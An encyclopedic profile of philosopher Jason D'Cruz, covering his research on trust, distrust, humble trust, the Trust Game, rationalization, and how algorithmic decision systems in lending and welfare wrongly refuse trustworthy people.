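# Jason D'Cruz: philosopher of trust at the University at Albany

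## Career and the move into AI research

Jason D'Cruz is a philosopher who writes mainly about trust: when people ought to give it, what harm they do by withholding it, and why they so often misjudge who deserves it. He is an associate professor at the University at Albany, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY), where he also directs the AI & Society College. He began working on artificial intelligence in 2021, with a grant to study what would make an AI system worthy of trust. He said at the time that distrust was a major obstacle to the adoption of AI. But persuading people to trust AI was a smaller task than working out what would make a system deserve trust, a question philosophers had debated about people for decades.

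His field is moral psychology, which studies how people think, feel and act when right and wrong are at stake. Its topics include what moves people to keep a promise, how they talk themselves into believing what suits them, and how much control they have over their feelings. D'Cruz's *Reasons to Renounce Distrust*, a short essay for a philosophy blog, opens with questions typical of the field, including what it could mean to give up distrust if a person can't switch off the feeling at will. This psychological question has to be answered before the moral one, because a duty to stop feeling something would be strange if nobody could carry it out.

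### Trust and mere reliance

Most philosophers hold that trust is a kind of reliance with something added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that the usual starting point is the moral philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 remark that those we trust can betray us, or at least let us down, while things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. A person who oversleeps because the alarm clock broke has reason to be annoyed but not to feel betrayed.

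Relying on something takes little more than planning around it. Trusting someone also means counting on them to be competent and willing, and leaving them some freedom to do otherwise. An employer who checks every receipt may still rely on her accountant, but she trusts him less than an employer who doesn't check them. Trust is also usually limited to a domain. People trust a dentist with their teeth but not with their savings, and D'Cruz is among the philosophers who write the relation as "A trusts B in domain D."

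Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. Baier thought it was goodwill, so trusting someone means counting on them to care. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought self-interest was enough, provided the other person wants to keep the relationship going. Others look for moral integrity. Still others accept any motive as long as the risk is low. The standard objection to this last view is that it erases the distinction between trust and reliance, since relying on a well-made alarm clock would then count as trusting it.

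On the face of it, an AI system is much more like the alarm clock than the accountant. It may be very dependable, but it is hard to say what goodwill would be in a program, and a user who feels betrayed by one has arguably mistaken what kind of thing it is. Some philosophers write about trust in robots, governments or science, but most would accept such talk only where this trust shares important features with trust between people. Anyone who uses "trustworthy AI" to mean more than a low failure rate should therefore explain which of those features apply to AI.

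### Education and early posts

D'Cruz has a BA from Yale and a PhD from Brown, according to his biography at CTG UAlbany, a research center at his university. He received the doctorate in 2009 with a dissertation titled "Imagination and Emotion in Action", according to Brown's *Ph.D. Placements*. His adviser was Nomy Arpaly, a philosopher who has argued that people can do the right thing for the right reasons while believing they are doing wrong.

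Before Albany, he taught at the Zhejiang Institute of Science and Technology in Hangzhou, China, and at Harvard College, and was a researcher at the University of Toronto's Joint Centre for Bioethics. His University at Albany faculty page, *Jason D'Cruz*, also lists work on trust and consent in bioethics, and on the philosophy of art. The topics in art are closely related to his dissertation. They include why people feel real fear or pity for characters they know are invented, and why readers resist when a story requires them to imagine that something cruel is right. Feelings about chatbots raise much the same puzzle as feelings about fictional characters, though D'Cruz didn't work on chatbots until later.

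The University at Albany's *Graduate placement* lists D'Cruz as chair of Brandon Lee's 2013 dissertation on practical wisdom after situationism, the view that circumstances shape behavior more than character does. He spent the 2016-17 academic year as a visiting scholar at the Université de Montréal's Centre de recherche en éthique, writing a book on trust and distrust. In 2019 he published an article on humble trust, a stance that includes doubt about one's own feelings of trust and distrust.

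### The IBM project

An alliance between SUNY and IBM funded D'Cruz's move into AI research. Its grant program, which made its first awards in 2020, supports projects that University at Albany faculty and IBM researchers plan and carry out together, according to the university's *Four Faculty Members Win SUNY-IBM AI Research Grants* (2024). D'Cruz received $100,000 in 2021 for a project called "Trustworthy AI from a User Perspective", according to the university's *Making Artificial Intelligence Truly Trustworthy* (2021). The grant was for one year, starting that fall, with the possibility of renewal. He and Saleh Afroogh, then a doctoral student in philosophy, set out to lay the foundations of a framework for assessing how far AI systems deserve trust.

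D'Cruz described the aim as mainly theoretical, but he hoped that working with IBM's engineers and human-computer interaction specialists would eventually affect the design of actual systems. He explained the general difficulty using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that people call a machine intelligent to the extent that they can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, yet have no reliable way to make sure those objectives match their own.

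The project took up two narrower problems. One was opacity, which engineers call the "black box" problem: how can it be rational to trust a system's output when nobody fully understands the process behind it? The other was overconfidence. D'Cruz wanted to know how to design systems that can reliably report whether they are able to do a task a user gives them, and explain why.

Opacity alone doesn't make trust unreasonable. Patients trust surgeons whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and nobody can inspect another person's brain. But patients usually have other evidence, such as the surgeon's training, her colleagues' opinion of her, and her readiness to admit when a case is beyond her. An overconfident system doesn't give its users that last kind of evidence. If it answers an impossible question as confidently as an easy one, they have no hint of when to check, and its opacity then matters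 a great deal. Opacity would matter much less if the system reported its own limits accurately.

Engineers already had a partial measure of this sort of accuracy, called calibration. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent of them are right. D'Cruz and Afroogh were also asking for an explanation of why a system can or can't do the job, which a confidence score doesn't provide.

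### Rich trustworthiness

The project's goal was AI that is "richly trustworthy", a term D'Cruz and Afroogh took from the Australian philosopher Karen Jones. Alfano and Huijts quote her 2012 definitions in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*. She first defines plain trustworthiness: B is trustworthy toward A in some domain if B is competent in it and would treat A's counting on B as a compelling reason to do what A is counting on B to do.

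All of that can be true of a person without anybody knowing it. Alfano and Huijts point out that people who need help then have to guess whom to ask, or manage alone, and the trustworthy person misses out on the credit and resources that come with being someone others count on. Jones therefore adds a condition about signals. B is richly trustworthy toward A if B is willing and able to signal reliably to A the domains in which A can count on B, and if such domains exist. The last requirement excludes someone who reliably tells others that they shouldn't depend on him for anything.

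A mechanic who is good with brakes and says she doesn't work on transmissions meets the definition for her customers. Another mechanic may be just as good with brakes, but he accepts every job whether or not he can do it, so his customers can't tell where his skill ends.

For an AI system, D'Cruz took the condition about signals to require self-monitoring. The system would have to continuously assess its own changing functioning and signal what people can trust it to do, in a form that both humans and other AI systems can read. He considered this a step beyond "comprehensibility", because people might understand how a system works and still not know whether it will serve them in the case at hand. A richly trustworthy system would give them accurate signals about "exactly which human dependencies it can and cannot respond to". Such a translation program might handle business letters well but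 warn users that it can't reliably translate dialect verse before they rely on the result.

Alfano and Huijts name two main ways people show that others can depend on them. They can be open about their reasoning as well as their conclusions, or they can get someone the audience already trusts to vouch for them. Opaque AI systems can't reveal much of their reasoning, so a lot depends on the accuracy of their self-reports. Vouching looks more promising. In Alfano and Huijts's sense, a person who vouches for another becomes accountable for the other's failures. An outside tester could in principle do that for an AI system, though few would be keen to.

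The idea applies only partly to machines. Engineers can build signals and test them, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for a machine to treat someone's dependence on it as a compelling reason, which is the part of Jones's account that makes it an account of trust. A system that fully met D'Cruz's requirement but had no reasons of its own would still resemble an alarm clock, though an excellent one that warns when its battery is low. That might be most of what a user needs, but "richly reliable" would be a more accurate name for it. The 2021 plan did not resolve this problem.

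### From the grant to the chatbots

The grant also brought D'Cruz a lasting collaborator in Kush Varshney, a distinguished research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. CTG UAlbany notes that the two worked closely on the project. Afroogh, who also worked with Varshney, completed a dissertation on trustworthy AI under D'Cruz's supervision in 2023 and went on to a research post at the University of Texas at Austin. In his department profile, *Saleh Afroogh, PhD '23* (2025), he credits D'Cruz's course on theories of trust with laying the foundation for his research. D'Cruz's joint papers with IBM researchers include *Humble Machines* (2022), which applies humble trust to AI systems that may misjudge trustworthy people.

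In October 2024 D'Cruz won a further grant from the alliance, one of 14 across the SUNY system that year. Under the same title as before, his group now set out to study how people relate to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These models had made it easy for people to treat software as if it could feel and understand right and wrong. The group by now included engineers and cognitive psychologists as well as ethicists. One of its examples was a chatbot that apologizes for an error and so appears to take responsibility for it. By Jones's standard such an apology is a poor signal, because it invites people to count on the system being answerable when it may not be. The group wanted to give designers a framework for reducing the risks of anthropomorphism, the habit of treating things as though they had human minds. Around this time D'Cruz also wrote a paper on empathic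 AI with the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom.

### The AI & Society College and Harvard

The university put D'Cruz in charge of its new AI & Society College in April 2025, with the engineer Hany Elgala as associate director. The college helps Albany's nine existing schools and colleges build AI into their teaching, across 59 undergraduate majors and more than 150 graduate programs. Despite its name, it doesn't enroll students itself. *UAlbany Launches New AI & Society College, Research Center* (Carleo-Evangelist, 2025) gives the example of a communication major who takes a seven-credit "microcredential" in AI, which faculty in the student's department would design with the college's support.

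SUNY had called for proposals, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced initial funding of $2.4 million over three years. The same money paid for a linked AI & Society Research Center, according to the University at Albany's *AI & Society Research Center*. Eric Stern, a professor of emergency management and homeland security, directs the center, so D'Cruz's part of the project is mostly curriculum.

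The college does much of its work through fellowships for faculty and doctoral students. The University at Albany's *AI & Society College* lists a wide range of projects for 2026-27. Muntasir Masum, an epidemiologist, is rebuilding a graduate statistics course so that students learn to write code without AI before they use it for analysis. Camela Hughes, who directs a cold case center, is making a simulation in which students practice investigating cold cases. The project closest to D'Cruz's interests is Daniel Coutu's philosophy dissertation on why officials defer to AI in government decisions and which tasks they can reasonably delegate to it.

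D'Cruz spent 2025-26 at Harvard as a Civil Discourse Fellow of the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics. According to the center's *Announcing the 2025-26 Fellows-in-Residence, Civil Discourse Fellows, and Graduate Fellows*, he went there to work on a book about trust and moral courage. In June 2026, he recorded an episode of the podcast *Sing for Science* at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute with the musician Sean Ono Lennon and the psychologist Anat Perry. Lennon had made an album about an AI system that turns the world into paperclips, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. D'Cruz thinks the story illustrates how hard it is for developers to set the right constraints in advance, Wallace reports in *Sean Ono Lennon talks human empathy, AI with Harvard fellows*. He had taken a similar worry from Russell five years before.

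The fellowship had ended by August 2026, when the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Sean Ono Lennon talks human empathy, AI with Center Fellow-in-Residence* (2026) called him a former fellow. He was still an associate professor at Albany and director of the college that month. In *UAlbany Philosophy Professor Chats AI Ethics, Empathy with Sean Ono Lennon*, Bump (2026) quoted him as saying that a big part of the college's mission was to get people in the arts, humanities and sciences talking together about what AI will do to the way people deal with one another.

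## What he argues about trust, distrust and self-deception

In *Trust and Distrust*, a 2020 handbook chapter, D'Cruz argues that a person can lack trust in someone without distrusting them. He calls trust and distrust contraries, which can't both hold but can both fail, as when soup is neither hot nor cold. Contradictories, by contrast, leave no middle ground, since a whole number must be either even or odd. D'Cruz neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues on financial planning, for example, because he lacks evidence either way.

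The philosopher Paul Faulkner doubts that this middle ground is always there. He thinks that when people trust someone as a general background attitude and then stop, they are left with distrust. D'Cruz replies that Faulkner has described losing trust, which is different from never having had it. Even losing trust needn't end in distrust. Suppose we learn that a colleague who has been reliable for years had no other feasible option. Her record is no longer good evidence that she is trustworthy, but it isn't evidence against her either.

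### Distrust as a refusal to entrust

Distrust is also more than a decision not to rely on someone. D'Cruz borrows a test from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a person who discovers that she wrongly distrusted a friend owes him an apology, but would owe him nothing for merely failing to notice how sociable he is. Hawley explained the difference by arguing that to distrust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it but not rely on him to meet it.

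D'Cruz finds two cases that Hawley's account doesn't handle well. In one, a new law graduate asks to represent his uncle in a difficult court case. The uncle may be sure of his nephew's commitment and still distrust him, if he thinks a lawyer ought to know when he isn't ready. In the other, a financier has bought insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He meets Hawley's conditions for distrust, because he believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and he isn't relying on them to do it. But it sounds odd to say that he distrusts them, since he profits if they default. D'Cruz suggests that the missing element is a threat, and that distrust is essentially defensive.

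He had already worked out a similar model in his blog essay on renouncing distrust. D'Cruz starts there with entrusting, which he writes as "X entrusts g to Y", where g is some good that X cares about. X assumes that Y won't harm g, but needn't expect Y to do anything in particular with it, as when a parent leaves a child with a neighbor for the evening. To distrust people is to refuse to entrust something to them, or to withdraw from relying on them, because one sees them as ill-willed, incompetent or lacking integrity. A parent who decides against asking the neighbor only because she looks tired isn't distrusting her. Wanting to withdraw is enough for distrust, so a patient in a town with one doctor can distrust him and still keep the appointment.

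On this model, suspicion is enough for distrust, even without a confident prediction that the other person will misbehave. The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy has defended a version that requires such a prediction. She reconstructs Martin Luther King's distrust of white moderates as a confident belief that they would not, on their own, act as justice required. D'Cruz thinks many ordinary cases are vaguer. A patient may suspect that a doctor is inattentive, or too fond of gifts from drug companies, without being able to name one thing the doctor will fail to do. Because distrust can rest on suspicion alone, it is very easy to fall into, which is part of why D'Cruz worries about it.

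Distrust also spreads more easily than trust. A homeowner can trust an electrician with the wiring and have no view about his plumbing. But if he offers to do the wiring and she turns him down because she doubts his skill, she probably also thinks he doesn't know his own limits, which gives her reason to doubt his offer to fix the pipes. In Karen Jones's terms, he has failed to be richly trustworthy.

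### The argument for humble trust

In October 2016 a man lost consciousness on a Delta flight from Detroit to Minneapolis. Dr. Cross, a Black physician sitting two rows away, offered to help. A flight attendant called her "sweetie", told her to put her hand down and said the crew was looking for actual physicians, which delayed the man's care. D'Cruz points out that the insult went beyond the tone, because the attendant had to be assuming either that Cross was lying about her credentials or that she didn't know whether she was a doctor. The attendant could have stayed neutral, neither trusting nor distrusting Cross, by asking every volunteer the same quick question about their training.

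D'Cruz's 2019 article on humble trust makes a general argument about cases like this one. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Feelings of distrust are often wrong about who deserves them.
2. Unwarranted distrust insults and demoralizes people.
3. It tends to bring about the behavior that the distrustful person fears.
4. People who distrust wrongly seldom find out.
5. So people have moral reason to question their distrust, and sometimes to entrust others with things they value in spite of it.

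The evidence for the first step comes largely from psychology. Siena College's *Philosophy Colloquium* (2018) describes a talk in which D'Cruz discussed a study of how people judge faces. Participants saw a turned-down mouth and a furrowed brow as signs of untrustworthiness, though he told the audience that faces don't correlate with integrity. He also cites a field experiment on Airbnb, in which hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than guests with distinctively white names. The profiles were otherwise identical, so the hosts can't have been responding to the guests' conduct. These studies mostly concern strangers, so they are much weaker evidence against distrust of someone known for years.

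For the second step, D'Cruz relies on testimony. The philosopher Laurence Thomas wrote in 1990 that he had sometimes looked over his shoulder to see what danger a white person was reacting to, then realized that the person was reacting to him. Thomas said that Black men rarely enjoy "the public trust", by which he meant having strangers regard them as morally decent. People can cause this harm without speaking. According to *Can You Trust Your Distrust?*, another report of the Siena talk, published in The Promethean, D'Cruz opened with the example of a Black man who hears drivers lock their car doors as he walks through a white neighborhood.

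In the third and most ambitious step, D'Cruz offers several ways in which distrust could confirm itself. Someone who believes that nothing he does will prove him trustworthy has less incentive to try. He also gets fewer chances to show himself that he is reliable, and he misses the encouragement of other people's hopes for him. D'Cruz cites a 1974 study of job interviews in which Black applicants did worse when white interviewers sat farther away and made less eye contact. That is good evidence that people respond to low expectations, but it concerns interview performance rather than honesty. Thomas goes further and says it is very nearly impossible, psychologically, to live morally without social affirmation. This is surely too strong, because many people who are distrusted all their lives remain scrupulously honest. The argument requires only that distrust tends to make people less trustworthy.

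Even without the third step, the fourth would make distrust hard to correct. A man who lends his drill to a neighbor and never gets it back learns that he was wrong to trust her. If he refuses to lend it to another neighbor who would have returned it, he never finds out that he misjudged that neighbor. D'Cruz calls this asymmetrical feedback. Biased interpretation adds to the problem, since a person who already distrusts someone tends to read even a kind act as a trick. Over time the man will remember betrayals vividly but won't know about the people he was wrong to distrust.

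D'Cruz's response is humble trust, which combines skepticism about one's own feelings of trust and distrust, curiosity about who might respond well to trust, and a commitment to avoid distrusting the trustworthy. The skepticism extends to the warm feeling that a charming stranger produces. The commitment is harder to carry out, because people don't know in advance who is trustworthy. In practice it has to mean taking precautions against misplaced distrust, such as asking every volunteer on a plane the same question.

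This also answers the puzzle of how anyone could have a duty to give up a feeling. D'Cruz proposes that people renounce distrust through action, by entrusting someone with a thing they value while still feeling afraid or suspicious. This gives the other person a chance to respond well. If she does, the experience may change the feeling, which willpower would not have done.

Acting this way may offend the person being trusted. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi has discussed "therapeutic trust", which means relying on someone in order to make them more trustworthy. She points out that people may find it high-handed or insulting if they think the doubts about them are unreasonable. Dr. Cross, for example, would probably have resented a flight attendant who let her treat the patient just to build her character. Humble trust is less open to this complaint, because the person practicing it suspects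 that his own feeling is at fault rather than the person he distrusts. But D'Cruz notes that people reveal their distrust through posture and manner, so the other person may well notice his suspicion but not his humility.

### Who should take the risk

D'Cruz puts the responsibility for change mainly on the person who distrusts, partly because the person they distrust has few good options. A distrusted shopper can zip up her bag and keep her hands in view, but con artists also work hard at looking honest, so the effort may count against her. She can confront the shop assistant who follows her around, but he can easily deny it and may not even know he is doing it. If she is endlessly patient, she may lose some self-respect. D'Cruz thinks it sometimes works best for her to act as though she believes she is trusted, though he admits that this is uncertain and may feel false.

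An obvious objection to a general call to trust more is that it asks vulnerable people to take risks that are too great for them. D'Cruz himself raises this objection against Gandhi, who wrote in his *Delhi Diary* that people should trust even those they suspect of being enemies, since "brave people disdain distrust." D'Cruz asks what right anyone has to be brave on behalf of people in a more precarious position. A wealthy man who leaves his door unlocked risks losing a television, but a woman who has escaped a violent partner risks her own safety and that of any children she has.

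He replies that how much risk a person should accept depends on how much she stands to lose. The Badger Herald quotes him telling a University of Wisconsin audience that the risk of trusting "must be indexed to a person's vulnerability and precarity." In his 2019 article he also accepts that there can be moral reasons to be distrustful when the wellbeing of vulnerable people is at stake. Humble trust is therefore most demanding for people who are fairly secure, and they are the ones who distrust others in his main examples. In the Siena example, the drivers were in their cars when they feared a man on foot.

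I think this reply mostly succeeds.

Its weak point is that people often judge how vulnerable they are by how frightened they feel, and D'Cruz has told them to doubt that fear. A driver who locks his door at the sight of a Black pedestrian may sincerely believe that he is in danger. The indexing works only if it is based on the actual odds of harm. D'Cruz seems to have had this in mind at Siena, where, according to The Promethean, he asked his audience to consider how rarely anyone attacks a driver at a red light.

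### What the Trust Game can't show

If people are bad at telling who is trustworthy, a way to measure trustworthiness would help. For about two decades, researchers in economics, psychology and neuroscience have mostly used the Trust Game, an experiment devised by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe. In *What Does the Trust Game Measure?* (2025), D'Cruz argues that the game doesn't measure trustworthiness.

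Two strangers play one anonymous round. The sender starts with $10 and can send any part of it to the receiver. The experimenter triples whatever he sends. Suppose he sends all $10. The receiver could keep all $30, but she returns $15. Both players finish with $15, so the sender is $5 better off than if he had kept his money. On the standard interpretation, the $10 measures his trust and the $15 measures her trustworthiness.

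Receivers might return the same $15 for very different reasons. One does it because the sender was counting on her. Another likes equal splits, and would have shared the $30 with this stranger if she had found it on the sidewalk. A third feels sorry for anyone who might go home with nothing. Only the first treats the sender's dependence on her as a reason to act, which trustworthiness requires on Jones's account. Since the experimenter sees $15 in every case, D'Cruz concludes that the receiver's motive is indeterminate, and that researchers aren't entitled to read the returned money as a sign of trustworthiness.

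Keeping the money is just as hard to interpret. D'Cruz pointed out in 2019 that a receiver who keeps all $30 has followed the rules and broken no commitment, so it isn't clear that she has been untrustworthy.

Economists already knew about part of this problem. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, describe an experiment by Cox that compared the ordinary trust game with a version in which the senders were passive. The experimenter handed out equivalent sums, so the receivers had no act of trust to respond to. About a third of them still gave money away. The average was $2.06, compared with $4.94 in the ordinary game, which suggests that roughly two-fifths of the usual return is not a response to being trusted.

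Subtracting one average from the other is a sensible correction for a group, but it can't show why a particular receiver returned her $15. It also doesn't settle whether wanting to reciprocate is the same as being trustworthy. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi treat the desire to reciprocate as what people usually mean by trustworthiness, but someone who repays a favor from a person who expected nothing back is grateful rather than trustworthy.

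There is somewhat better evidence that the sender's half of the game measures trust. In *Does the Trust Game Measure Trust?*, Brülhart and Usunier (2012) found that senders gave no more to poor partners than to rich ones, which counts against the idea that they are mainly being charitable. In another experiment, Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people wanted better odds before trusting a person than before taking an equivalent gamble. They seem to dislike betrayal itself, not just losing money, as Baier's distinction between trust and reliance would suggest.

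A single round would be weak evidence of character in any case. D'Cruz (2015), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*, argues that genuine trust includes a belief that people are capable of robust dispositions, which hold across different situations. He thinks that if nobody had such dispositions, people would have to give up trust and suspend gratitude and resentment.

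### Rationalization as pretend deliberation

D'Cruz's work on self-deception starts from a different puzzle. Most philosophers agree that people can't consciously reason their way to a belief from considerations they regard as irrelevant to its truth. Offering someone a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat gives her a motive to believe it but won't persuade her that it's true. Yet people who rationalize seem to do something very similar. They tell themselves that an act isn't cheating because everyone does it, though they know that how common it is doesn't settle whether it's cheating.

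D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization as performative pretense*, claims that people who rationalize are only pretending to deliberate. They go through the motions of honest inquiry and act as if their reasons were good enough. The resulting attitude of pretense guides their actions and occupies their thoughts much as a belief would. Since it isn't a belief, the rule about forming beliefs doesn't apply to it.

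His main example is a promise in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood promises his dying father that he will look after his half-sisters, and decides to give them £3,000. His wife, Fanny, objects that this would rob their little boy. The couple halve the sum, then consider paying the sisters' mother £100 a year, until Fanny remarks that people always live forever when there is an annuity to be paid. They reduce this to an occasional present of £50, and finally to neighborly acts. Many of the things they mention are true, such as that the father didn't name a sum when he asked for the promise. They can't simply announce that they owe nothing, because their story has to be plausible enough for them to go along with it.

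In *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, D'Cruz contrasts this with the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of self-deception, in which people are trying to find the truth but demand less evidence for the answer they want. A rationalizer has usually settled on the answer beforehand. D'Cruz supports this by pointing to people's contempt for rationalizers, which he thinks shows that they suspect rationalizers of knowing better. That isn't decisive, since people also blame one another for careless thinking. Better evidence is that when a friend exposes a rationalization, the rationalizer tends to feel that he knew all along how flimsy it was.

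Few people would say that rationalizing feels like pretending, but D'Cruz replies that a method actor can also forget that he is pretending. He is willing to call rationalization merely "pretense-like" if readers prefer. The danger is that the pretense can turn into real belief. An actor has at least decided to play a part, whereas a chronic rationalizer with no honest friends may end up deluded. In a later post, *Rationalization is Imaginative*, D'Cruz adds that excuses prepared in advance let people do wrong and still feel good about themselves.

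D'Cruz doesn't link this work to trust in either of the two papers. The closest he comes is a passing remark in his handbook chapter that people who distrust others may be self-deceived about it. The two subjects are still related, because humble trust depends on people questioning their own suspicions, and a skilled rationalizer can do that and find himself justified every time. If D'Cruz is right about rationalization, some people will need an honest friend as well as humility to correct their suspicions.

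### Trust and courage

The book D'Cruz worked on at Harvard is about trust and moral courage, which he has also discussed in talks. In the abstract for one of them, UC Irvine's *Courage to Trust*, he returns to Gandhi's remark about brave people. He finds it extreme, with perhaps a whiff of bravado, but thinks it contains an insight. Trust naturally makes people afraid, and it takes courage to manage that fear to gain things such as intimacy and solidarity. Withdrawing trust out of fear can therefore sometimes be a form of cowardice. This is a harsher charge than the one in his work on humble trust, where the distrustful person mostly misjudges others.

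In the Wisconsin talk he also argued that trust is more than a way of getting things done through other people. His example was a conversation held for its own sake, in which each person may discover something about themselves as well as about the other. The Badger Herald quotes him as saying that this is impossible "without deep unguardedness towards each other." He followed Aristotle in placing courage between recklessness and cowardice, at a point that depends on the person. Someone who has been seriously betrayed may show great courage in trusting another person even a little.

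## Whether AI can judge who deserves trust

Banks, welfare offices and courts use software to predict what people will do. D'Cruz thinks this software can wrong people in much the same way as a suspicious shop assistant does. *Humble Machines*, which he wrote with Bran Knowles of Lancaster University and John Richards and Kush Varshney of IBM, argues that many of these systems turn away too many people who deserve trust. In later papers he argues that even a perfect forecast of someone's behavior wouldn't settle whether that person is trustworthy.

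*Humble Machines* calls a system distrustful when its owners have set it to avoid trusting untrustworthy people, even if it then rejects many trustworthy ones. The paper doesn't attribute feelings of suspicion to the software.

### How caution produces wrongful refusals

A lender can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Call their costs C_FP and C_FN, and let p be the applicant's chance of repaying. Approving the loan has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the lender loses money only if she defaults. Refusing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Approval is therefore cheaper when

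(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the lender should approve if

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a default costs the lender 9 and the loss of a good customer costs it 1. The threshold is then 9/10, or 0.9, and the lender refuses an applicant whose chance of repaying is 0.85. Out of 100 applicants like her, it turns away 85 who would have repaid in order to avoid 15 who wouldn't. If C_FN rises to 3, the threshold falls to 9/12, or 0.75, and she gets the loan. (The formula in the paper's appendix has the two costs the wrong way round, though the text and graphs beside it treat them correctly.)

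The forecast was the same both times, but the lender gave a different weight to wrongly refusing her. A lender's accounts record the interest it lost but not the insult to her or the home she couldn't buy. *Humble Machines* recommends that organizations count those harms too.

At the original costs, approving her leaves the lender 0.50 worse off on average, which a bank with competitors may not accept. The paper concedes that misplaced distrust is hard to connect to an organization's "bottom line" and relies mainly on the moral case. That case is stronger for a welfare office, whose purpose is to pay people what they are entitled to. The moral case is also less one-sided than the paper suggests. A default can ruin the borrower's credit record as well as cost the lender money, so some of the harm to applicants belongs in C_FP.

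### Why the mistakes stay hidden

Suppose a lender's model gives a group of applicants a score of 0.85 when 95 percent of them would repay. If the lender requires a score of 0.9, it refuses them all and never collects the repayments that would show the score was too low. If the model had overrated them, defaults would soon have exposed the error. Engineers call this the selective labels problem. It is the same asymmetrical feedback D'Cruz had described in people.

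Developers who believe that most claimants are cheating can make the problem worse, because they may take a high rejection rate as proof that the system works. *Humble Machines* cites Indiana, where a governor who considered the welfare system wasteful and fraudulent paid for software to cut its costs. Thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to, and an automated message gave the reason as their "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". One refusal can also lead to others, because landlords, insurers and employers all consult credit scores. A score reflects missed payments but not their cause, such as a hospital stay.

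The paper uses this to explain why much of the public distrusts AI, arguing that people fear, with good reason, that it will misjudge them. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it with a survey or an experiment, and its cases vary in how well they fit. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits well, because a system designed to detect fraud led officials to penalize innocent families. In the British Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software reported shortfalls at local branches, and more than 700 of the people who ran them faced prosecution. But the distrust came from managers who believed the software, which had no threshold for trusting anyone. Many of the accused paid up because they couldn't prove they hadn't stolen the money.

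### The proposed remedies

*Humble Machines* turns the three parts of humble trust into changes that engineers can make:

- Look for evidence that the usual records miss. Some lenders in East Africa use mobile phone data to assess people without bank accounts.
- Approve some borderline applicants at random and see what they do, or start with a lenient threshold and tighten it as evidence comes in.
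- Assign a higher cost to false negatives.
- Pass cases to a person when the system is unsure, which engineers call a reject option.
- Explain refusals, tell people how to appeal, and keep checking who is being refused.

Random approval is the most direct way to get the missing evidence, since it is the only item on the list that shows what rejected people would have done. The reject option works only if the system estimates its own uncertainty accurately, and the paper notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Gathering more evidence can reduce applicants' privacy, because a lender that studies their phone records learns a great deal about them.

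Software has one advantage over people here, because a developer can lower a threshold, while people can't switch off their own suspicion at will. By 2023 the four authors were calling their approach "Humble AI". They had also added a warning that predicting whether people will keep a commitment isn't the same as assessing whether they are trustworthy, a problem that no threshold could address.

### The case of GH

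In 2020 a woman who gave her initials as GH wrote to Anna Tims, an advice columnist at the Guardian. Four years earlier, her bank had recorded a default after she missed three payments on a student overdraft. At the time she was living with an abusive partner who received her maternity pay, and she had no money of her own. She found out about the default only after leaving him, and then paid it off at £60 a month, but her credit score was still too low for her to buy a home.

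*The Empathy Gap* (D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney, 2022) uses her letter to distinguish forecasting from judging character. Being under an abuser's control is a morally excusing condition, so it would be wrong to blame GH for the missed payments. What excuses people can differ from what predicts their behavior. A model might find that people in the Tottenham area of London repay more reliably when the local football team is winning, but a defeat would not excuse a missed payment. And if people who missed payments because of abuse went on to default as often as anyone else with missed payments, knowing about the abuse would not improve the forecast, but the abuse would still excuse GH.

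Their other example is a friend who promises to meet you at the airport but doesn't come because he has rushed his partner to the hospital with a severe allergic reaction. You have no reason to trust him less, but you would have had one if he had left her. Another friend does turn up, but only because a radio story about airports happened to remind him. If you judged the two friends by their records, you would trust the wrong one. D'Cruz later made a similar point about the Trust Game.

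A lender could accept all of this and reply that it only forecasts repayment and doesn't judge GH's character. D'Cruz and colleagues answer that people inevitably take "too risky" as a judgment of who they are. That seems too strong as a general claim, since young drivers pay more for insurance without feeling accused of dishonesty. The claim is much more convincing when a landlord or employer treats a credit score as a sign of good character.

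Designers could also write an exception for documented abuse into the scoring rules. The paper accepts this, but says that someone with "normative competence", the ability to grasp what counts as a moral reason, must first see that the rules need the exception. Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon studied tenant screening by interviewing 88 people involved in leasing decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, landlords who judged case by case could make an exception for one person, while those who used algorithms had to specify exceptions in advance for whole categories, often including medical debt. Ari Waldman, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, notes that landlords who used algorithms made no exception for blameless tenants with past evictions, because it would also have covered the worst tenants. For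 an algorithm to make an exception for GH, someone would have had to anticipate her situation, and her credit report would have had to record it.

### Empathy and the right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that people like GH have a claim against whoever applies the rule to them. A rule that is accurate on average may still be wrong for her, so the decision-maker must take care to exclude that possibility, and must take more care when a mistake would do more harm. Cen and Raghavan compare this duty to *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider the individual offender. The right doesn't guarantee a favorable decision. The right matters more with algorithms because they can repeat a mistake widely. A résumé that one employer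 dislikes may appeal to another, but if every employer uses the same software, they may all reject the same applicant.

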